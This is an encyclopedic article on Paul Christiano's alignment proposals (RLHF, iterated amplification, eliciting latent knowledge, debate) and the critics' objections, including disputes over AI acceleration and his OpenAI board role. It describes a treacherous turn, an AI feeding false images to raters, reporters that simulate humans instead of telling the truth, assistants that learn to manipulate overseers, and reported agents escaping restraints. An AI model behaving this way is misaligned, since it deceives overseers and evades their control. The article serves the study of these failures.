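# Criticisms of Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment, and his replies

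## What Christiano proposed

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseers intend, even when they cannot check its work. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

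Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, he defined it as the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. This is separate from how capable the AI is, so an aligned system can be incompetent and a misaligned one can be very good at its job. He worries about a world that has handed nearly all its thinking to machines, which would be like having ten bad employees for every human.

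Christiano dates his basic view of the problem to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the model to produce actions that score well. He preferred this to writing down human values as a formula. His later proposals mostly keep this approach but change how much help the evaluators get.

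### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a high numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got the reward from people's judgments instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs three processes at once:

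1. An agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. A second network, the reward model, supplies the reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and marks which clip they prefer.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Write r(a) for the total reward that the model assigns to clip a. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

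P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If r(a) is 3 and r(b) is 1, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people actually made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 88% to 84% and stops any prediction from rising above 95%. For a language model, a and b are two answers to the same request, and the formula stays the same.

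The method needed little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, and no one had to define a backflip in code. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, the agent performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as it did with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

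A reward model that is only partly right can produce odd behavior. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same rally over and over. Collecting new comparisons throughout training guards against this because people can see the odd behavior and rate it lower.

That remedy works only when people can see the problem, and Christiano expected it to fail with more capable systems for two reasons. First, the consequences of what they do are hard to evaluate. Anyone can recognize a backflip, but few people can tell from looking at an economic policy or the settings of a large computer network whether it will turn out well, so training will reward whatever looks good to the rater. Second, a model might behave well until it is in a position to turn on its overseers,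 and then do so too suddenly for anyone to detect or correct it. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn. Good ratings during training are poor evidence against it, since such a model would earn them too.

He did not know when either problem would become fatal. It might be before or after AI became powerful enough to transform society, including alignment research. But he thought many of the possible fixes would also require learning from slow and expensive human judgments, so they would need RLHF as a component.

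### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposed solution to the evaluation problem. The person overseeing the model uses it as an assistant, so the overseer becomes more capable as the model does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the fullest early account.

A person, H, receives a question too hard to answer alone, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, A[n], and combines the replies. Together, H and the copies are slower but more capable than A[n] alone. The developers then train a new model, A[n+1], to produce in one step the answer that the whole team would have reached. This training is called distillation. H then works with copies of A[n+1], and the cycle repeats.

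One task in the 2018 experiments amounts to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose there are 64 cards, every shuffle sends the card in a given position to the same new position, and H wants to know where the card in position 5 will be after twelve shuffles. H can only look up the effect of a single shuffle, so H splits the problem into two questions that each cover only six shuffles. H asks one copy where a card in position 5 will be after six shuffles, and the copy answers 40. H then asks another copy where a card in position 40 will be after six shuffles, and that copy answers 17, which is the answer to the original question.

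The model first learns to answer for two or three shuffles, which H can work out by lookup alone. With copies of the model that can do this, H can answer for four to seven shuffles and, once the copies have learned those, for eight to fifteen. Five such levels are enough to reach 63.

The method is intended for much less clearly defined problems. Suppose that H has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask the copies to compare the designs' usefulness and costs, and to search each design for risks. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction part involves finding similar projects and seeing what they cost. H has no correct answer to check against. Weighing a cheaper line against a more reliable one involves value judgments, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn H's judgments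 along with the facts. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the next model can learn from the better result.

The argument for safety is inductive. Suppose A[n] is trying to help H. A team of H and several copies of A[n] should also be trying to do what H wants, and a model that faithfully imitates the team should be trying to do the same. Training starts with a weak model, and alignment should pass from each version to the next, while the overseer stays slightly more capable than the model being trained. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous organization of copies of H. If each question is split into ten subquestions, a tree five levels deep contains more than 100,000 copies.

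The induction works only if amplification and distillation both preserve alignment. A team of individually well-behaved members must also behave well as a group, and distillation must keep that good behavior. Distillation also discards the tree of subquestions, so the trained model will generally reach its answers by a different route than H did.

The 2018 experiments gave encouraging evidence about the training procedure. On five toy problems, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program, not H, split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results gave no evidence on whether humans can break up interesting real-world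 tasks.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

By 2021 Christiano thought the worst difficulties would remain even if amplification worked as planned. A trained model might learn things about the world that no team of assisted humans could work out with reasonable effort. Someone would have to get that knowledge out of the model directly, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves.

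An AI system runs the vault's many locks, sensors and machines. Its main component is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. People judge these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would like. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that stops the thief can therefore get the same rating as one that lets the thief leave a convincing fake.

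The predictor, however, must somehow represent the switch. If nothing inside it reflected that a fake would replace the diamond, it could not have correctly predicted what the camera would show. In this sense, the model "knows" something that its overseers do not.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the developers must train the reporter on those and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones. Two very different reporters would answer the training questions correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

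| What happens in the vault | What a person watching believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

The training data can include reliable labels only for situations like those in the top two rows, where the two reporters always agree, so they get the same scores. If the people labeling the data make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

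ARC's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Sometimes the mapping is simple. For example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in the robber's bag, while the predictor might track what occupies each point in space. A short program could then check every point and report where the diamond is. If the predictor uses stranger concepts, there may be no such simple program.

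More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his colleagues did not want to depend on them. They thought a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and they disliked the idea of having to keep adding more to protect a diamond from its own security system.

### The worst-case method

Christiano and colleagues rejected the simple training strategy for the vault because it could plausibly produce a human simulator, although nobody has shown that it would. Christiano set this standard for his research in *My research methodology* (2021). Whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be, he wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

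Christiano alternates between proposing an alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is too inefficient to compete with an unsafe alternative. He tests each story by filling in details, and drops it if it contradicts itself or something known about the world. If even one story holds up, he revises the algorithm or looks for a different one. If none does, the algorithm is ready for someone to build and test.

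RLHF fails this standard. In Christiano's story, the AI finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to feed the cameras false images that please the human raters, who approve. He thought this would probably happen eventually, though it might take a long time, and the possibility was enough for his purposes.

A story about how a proposal could fail can itself turn out to be impossible. Against a later proposal, which searches for models of the world that humans can understand, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates everything at the level of atoms. He then noticed that no computer can run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the problem returned in a version of the story where the AI's model of the world was less extreme but still alien.

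The ELK report turns the method into a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who looks for counterexamples. After the breaker produces the human simulator, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool an onlooker, and label the results truthfully. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more careful onlooker, one who would catch every trick a human could devise but miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. The builder then proposes AI assistants that teach people this physics. The breaker answers that training a network to predict the world may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain it, so people could fall behind again.

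Christiano gave three reasons why holding an algorithm to such a severe standard could make the research easier. First, inventing one failure story is often quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Second, researchers can work on simple, extreme cases, since a sound algorithm has to handle those as well. Third, a solution found this way has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive. The ELK report adds the concern that a technique that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another.

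In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected even a failed search to turn up useful "hard cases", simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments mattered. Even if the theory succeeded, he thought the applied work would far exceed it.

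Critics object that RLHF sped up the development of dangerous AI and that amplification and ELK cannot work. They also argue that Christiano was wrong to expect AI to transform the economy gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and that he is too close to the companies building AI.

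## Whether RLHF and his ties to AI companies sped up dangerous AI

Two of the objections to Christiano are about how work meant to make AI safer could strengthen the companies building dangerous systems. Training a model to do what people want makes it easier to sell, and a respected safety researcher who works with an AI company may make the company look more responsible than it is.

Christiano accepts part of this criticism. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2023), he said that AI needs some degree of alignment to be usable, so improving alignment adds to AI's other harms. For example, even a dictator now needs the cooperation of many people, but could one day rely on obedient machines instead. Still, Christiano thought it would be crazy for a policymaker worried about AI to start by cutting alignment research, because limiting computing power or capabilities would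 do more good.

### How much ChatGPT sped up AI

About two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF, in which he wrote that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' bottom line. This baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He also thought it gave developers a way to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

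Christiano at first called Habryka's $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He thought that GPT-3, GPT-4, better chips and the existence of Google had all affected investment too, and that crediting each with an effect that large would explain far more variation than there was. Habryka replied with a rough calculation that put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. If that total could vary by about half from year to year, and half of the variation depended on which products took off, products could change it by $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, a share he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

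Christiano had been using a much narrower definition of AI investment. He said he could probably accept the $10 billion figure under the broader definition, and he also found a flaw in his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up, not their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

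Christiano guessed that an extra $10 billion, which is 2–5% of $200–500 billion, would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

Much of the gap comes from Habryka's guess that each dollar ChatGPT brought in would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as a typical dollar of AI investment, because more of the money would go directly toward building it. That multiplier alone turns Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks into three to ten. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race. Neither of them had data for these steps, and Habryka called his multiplier hugely uncertain. He was at least as worried about the number of companies involved.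 He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AI labs, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed.

These figures are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of them. If it accounts for half, Habryka's estimate for RLHF is four to eight weeks. In a footnote added to his defense much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, though not among the top ten.

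### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano lowered his estimate from weeks to days based on two claims about what would have happened without RLHF. The first was that ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good dialogue, would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had designed it for conversation with the public, made it easy to try, and released it when few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

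His evidence came from two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. This is weaker support than it appears, because both models learned from human ratings. The comparison therefore tests the reinforcement learning step, not human feedback in general. OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data.

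A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Habryka believed, based on guesses by the writer Gwern, that Microsoft had given Sydney supervised training on chat transcripts but not RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a product that companies could sell and one they couldn't.

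Another participant in the discussion blamed Sydney's behavior on poor training by Microsoft. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with reinforcement learning. Habryka thought this was plausible, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT did not. One product with an unknown training recipe can't settle the question. But the episode weakens Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models, because models that differ modestly on ordinary requests may differ greatly when thousands of people are trying to provoke them.

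### Whether someone else would have done it

Second, Christiano claimed that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT according to Patel's interview *John Schulman*, already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have found RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

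Habryka did not find the example convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano's circle. The only other lab he knew of with its own system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. This is decent evidence that RLHF would have arrived later without the safety researchers, but it doesn't show much about how much later. Once chatbots were worth billions of dollars, companies would have had a strong reason to look for it.

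Another commenter argued that if someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to get things done sooner. His team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, which gave safety researchers a head start on the harder problems that come after it. But the methods for those problems mostly failed on the models of the time. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the work, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF.

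He also thought that critics were focusing on the wrong thing, and that the stronger charge was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models in the first place.

### The overhang argument

Even if RLHF did speed up AI, Christiano doubted that holding it back would have helped much. He compared the idea to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against them. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they discovered what the models could do. Researchers call this pent-up progress an overhang.

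Low spending can also create an overhang, because companies that are still spending little on training when AI becomes dangerous can increase spending very quickly. Christiano therefore preferred that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had models close to being dangerous, because only those would show the important failures.

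When Patel pressed him on the net effect in the 2023 interview, Christiano guessed that slowing AI development by a year would gain only four to six months, because researchers would later catch up on the easy improvements. He still favored slowing down, since by 2023 governments were beginning to prepare and extra time had become more valuable. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, but much less harm than a general acceleration of AI. Without ChatGPT, he reasoned, GPT-4 or its successor might have drawn people's attention to AI instead, leaving less time to respond.

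The argument depends on people using an early warning well. Nearly four years after ChatGPT, Christiano still did not think the industry was on track. Things might have gone even worse with a later warning, but the preparation he hoped would make up for faster progress has not been enough.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Critics also worried that RLHF would remove the visible symptoms of misalignment, leave the cause in place, and give developers a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and could also deliberately use weak raters and have stronger ones check the results, which would produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He thought companies that avoided RLHF would try many other quick fixes before turning to deeper solutions, or would just adopt RLHF later.

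Some critics considered RLHF more dangerous than training a model only to imitate people. Christiano thought this was probably false when the two models were equally useful, but was unsure and wanted experiments. He found it harder to answer the objection that the whole approach could never work for very capable AI. He didn't believe it, but said that if it were true, it would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of the benefits would disappear.

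In his September 2026 statement, Christiano warned that companies were training AI agents with reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can". An agent trained this way might seek power and cover its tracks, and he wrote that recent incidents suggested this risk was not just theoretical. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) described agents that had escaped their restraints and entered outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing.

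This gives reason to doubt that developers will notice misbehavior in time to study it. It does not contradict Christiano's defense of RLHF, since he had always expected simple versions to fail, and an agent's reward need not come from human ratings. It is also not evidence that RLHF concealed the problem.

### Posts at and around AI companies

The second charge concerns Christiano's career. Since 2017 he has moved between AI companies, outside organizations that check their work, and the government.

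| Period | Post | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Head of alignment research at OpenAI | Employee |
| From 2021 | Founder of ARC | Its evaluations team tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release |
| 2023–2024 | Member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust was to choose a majority of Anthropic's board in the long run |
| From April 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, later an adviser to its successor | Evaluation of companies' models for the government |
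| From September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation board and its Safety and Security Committee | Oversight of OpenAI, with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board |

Christiano did not leave OpenAI in protest. In his *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, he said he mainly wanted to do more theoretical work on alignment, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it.

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute, which NIST housed. According to its anonymous sources, they feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The safety researchers who object to his career worry instead that he is too accommodating toward AI companies.

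### Responsible scaling policies

That concern came up in 2023, when Christiano was urging AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's evaluations team, developed the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as stating what level of AI capabilities a company can handle safely with its current protections, and when further development or deployment would be too dangerous until those protections improve. For example, a company might promise to secure a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, before the model reaches a certain level of capability, and to pause if it fails to do so.

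Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argued that very good policies, properly carried out, could cut risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, in time for companies to strengthen their protections or stop. He worried most that companies would not adopt good policies or follow them. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that a lasting, enforced worldwide pause would reduce risk further, though he considered it costly and politically difficult.

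One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", because so much depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. Another critic, simeon_c, rejected the approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, which elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) lists among the main posts on the subject. Supporters were also asked to say prominently that they would prefer a worldwide pause, so that nobody mistook companies' voluntary promises for public policy.

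Patel raised the concern that a company that stops when its policy requires might fall behind a less careful competitor. Christiano conceded that companies might then decide to accept more risk, but he thought a published policy would still be useful as a model for regulation and as a record of what the company considered safe.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported Christiano's view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. In 2023 he had given poor security as one example of a reason to pause, and in 2026 he was still trying to persuade companies to pause.

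### The OpenAI board

Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he believed that the company could significantly reduce risk if it handled the challenge well. In his statement, he argued that international coordination would eventually be necessary, but that a leading developer could do a lot by itself, such as slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about the dangers of its models, and helping to develop shared safety standards. He did not mean his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the public to judge the company by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

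Some people still saw Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI nonprofit board as an endorsement or a surrender. On LessWrong, a critic who had also been affiliated with OpenAI replied to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) by arguing that AI companies had captured much of the safety community. The critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways", and took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about the company. The critic had already resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, because of Christiano's influence on its strategy. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal, and not a reassuring one.

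Another commenter defended a division of labor in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice, while others stay independent.

The critics' one concrete reason to doubt that Christiano would speak out was that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly. He confirmed this when a commenter asked, and explained how it had happened. He added that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still owned none. One commenter who had shared the concern found his explanation reasonable.

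How much Christiano can do depends on the committee's power. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the company but appoints all of its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the Safety and Security Committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is considerable formal power, but as a LessWrong commenter objected, most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company. Christiano's main fear, AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, could come true before any release.

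The committee also has to know what is happening and have time to act. In November 2025 it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. Helen Toner, who served on an earlier OpenAI board, has said that the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of its release on Twitter.

Christiano's appointment also limits his work for the government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses his help with evaluating other companies' models too.

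In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed the company's account and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Neither Christiano nor the committee is known to have commented publicly on the dismissals, and there is no evidence that either was involved.

He has continued to criticize OpenAI on other matters. In November, two months after joining its board, he named the company directly in remarks about weak security and the need to stop algorithmic work. According to Constantin, he was speaking as a private citizen and acknowledged that few people shared his view. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the prediction that the board seat would keep him from speaking honestly about OpenAI.

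## Whether amplification and ELK can work

Christiano defended RLHF as a first step toward methods for more capable systems. Some critics doubt that those later methods can work at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in detail against iterated amplification in 2018, and Christiano added replies to the same document. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a misunderstanding. He complained that Christiano's answer to one difficulty often seemed to make another worse, and he could not see a single version of the scheme that resolved them all.

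### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky argued that a team of well-meaning members need not be well-meaning as a whole. He compared such a team to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. The room produces good Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order a meal they would like.

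Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine workers who each live for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes in different directions without writing out the full table of those changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. No worker lives long enough to understand the technique. Yudkowsky thought they could succeed only by mechanically running some larger program that they didn't understand, in which case their good intentions would not influence what it did.

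Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming aligned parts always make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without adding the pressures, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still together carry out a dangerous search, in which case the method would fail. He suggested testing whether hard thinking can be split up without such a search, using simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

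Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, described how amplification could produce manipulative assistants without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks many copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to win H's approval quickly. After a few more rounds, H's assistants are extremely good at manipulating H, and H needs their help to notice the problem. Christiano could forbid this procedure, but his reply to Yudkowsky gives no general test for telling safe ways of combining agents from unsafe ones.

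Armstrong also objected that alignment depends on a system's tasks and powers. A spam filter may be harmless only because it can't influence what people send, so its good behavior is little evidence of how a more powerful successor would behave. A commenter answered that amplification is supposed to pass on a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control. That fits the narrow definition of alignment Christiano gave in AXRP (2021). A model can try to help without knowing everything its user values, so this answers much of the objection. But H still relies on the assistants' summaries, and Armstrong argued that even a strictly truthful summary can push H toward a particular choice.

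### Whether imperfect copies are safe

Yudkowsky's second objection concerned distillation. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have only that person's properties.

Imitating something perfectly can be harder than outperforming it. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to copy a human perfectly would probably be smarter than any human, and therefore already dangerous. If the copy only has to be good enough to fool people, it could have any harmful side effect that they can't detect.

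Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer, with access to the model's internal workings, that could recognize when the model had chosen an action because of a harmful side effect. He also wanted worst-case training that would either find the situations where a model was most likely to behave badly or prove that it wouldn't. An imperfect copy might then make many mistakes without working against its overseers. He said that if either method proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

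This makes amplification depend on solving something very close to ELK, because an overseer can't recognize a harmful side effect if the only information about it is inside the model. Amplification is therefore not much of a fallback if ELK fails.

The two also disagreed about when the danger starts. Yudkowsky thought a system powerful enough to predict complicated human judgments might already contain a hostile intelligence, in which case the first round of amplification would be fatal. Christiano replied that before people try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the overseer never has to be much less capable than the AI it oversees.

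He also argued that the first round needed only an AI like those that already existed, and challenged skeptics to predict what such systems would be unable to do. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would expect these systems to be of little help without additions such as memory and attention, and to develop hostile goals once developers added those features.

Later models are far more useful. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who now leads ARC again, wrote that language models could increasingly automate its technical work. He does not consider today's models aligned, but he does not expect them to take over either. The first round of amplification therefore looks less dangerous than Yudkowsky feared, though this is weak evidence about later rounds with much stronger models.

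### Whether it would cost too much

The third objection was to a plan Christiano had described earlier for getting honest imitations out of untrustworthy AI systems. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behavior, hoping that at least one was honest. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would have a real person do the task and discard the predictors that had been wrong.

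Running a million predictors could make the system a million times slower than a competitor's. Yudkowsky also estimated that catching the dishonest ones might take 14 million tests, each requiring a person to think for a day. That is 56,000 years of work at 250 working days a year.

Christiano thought that clever mathematics could greatly reduce the number of tests, but he had already become pessimistic about the plan, partly because even a million predictors might not be enough. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed", because companies that skipped the safety work could build the same capabilities much more cheaply.

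Christiano's own limit is hard to meet. The 2018 experiments stayed well within it, but they used only toy problems and left out the smarter overseer and the worst-case training. Another critic in the same debates expected an aligned AI to cost more to design, maintain and secure simply because it would be more complex.

Yudkowsky ended by saying he did not think the approach worked as it stood, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real. He thought they would also affect the alternatives, including the more abstract mathematical research that Yudkowsky's institute favored.

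### Tests of splitting up tasks

OpenAI tried a form of decomposition on a realistic task in 2021, with Christiano among the researchers. They trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, which were too long for it to read at once. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, until only one summary remained. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as ones written by people, but many read like lists of events.

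The result showed that people could supervise a task too long for them to check directly. But summarizing is unusually easy to divide. A fixed procedure split the text, so nobody had to work out how to divide the problem, which is the hard part of the transit example. The method can also lose a detail in an early chapter that becomes important only at the end.

Christiano had hoped to build an amplification prototype with language models around the end of 2018, and later called that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. He also admitted that his estimate of how large a model would need to be for decomposition and debate to work was off by a factor of about 100. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The error was large, but it concerned when the methods would start working, and much larger models were later built.

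Experiments with human debaters revealed a problem that larger models may not fix. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, so neither side can find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, but an honest opponent can't point to any one step as probably wrong.

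In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that reduces this problem. One AI breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. One assumption is that tiny changes in those estimates don't change the final answer, and it is unclear how often real problems satisfy it.

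Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT tested something close to Christiano's IQ argument the same year. They studied games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each model supervising the next. They estimated a 52% chance of successful oversight in a debate game, and 10% in a game of finding hidden backdoors in code, when the final model was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, the stronger player scores about 91% at that gap. The odds got worse as the gap grew. The games are simple, but the results suggest that small steps alone won't make the chain reliable.

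### Whether the worst-case standard is the wrong test

The dispute over ELK is instead about Christiano's worst-case standard. A method might fail this standard and still work on every system people actually build. The standard might also be impossible to meet, as Christiano acknowledged.

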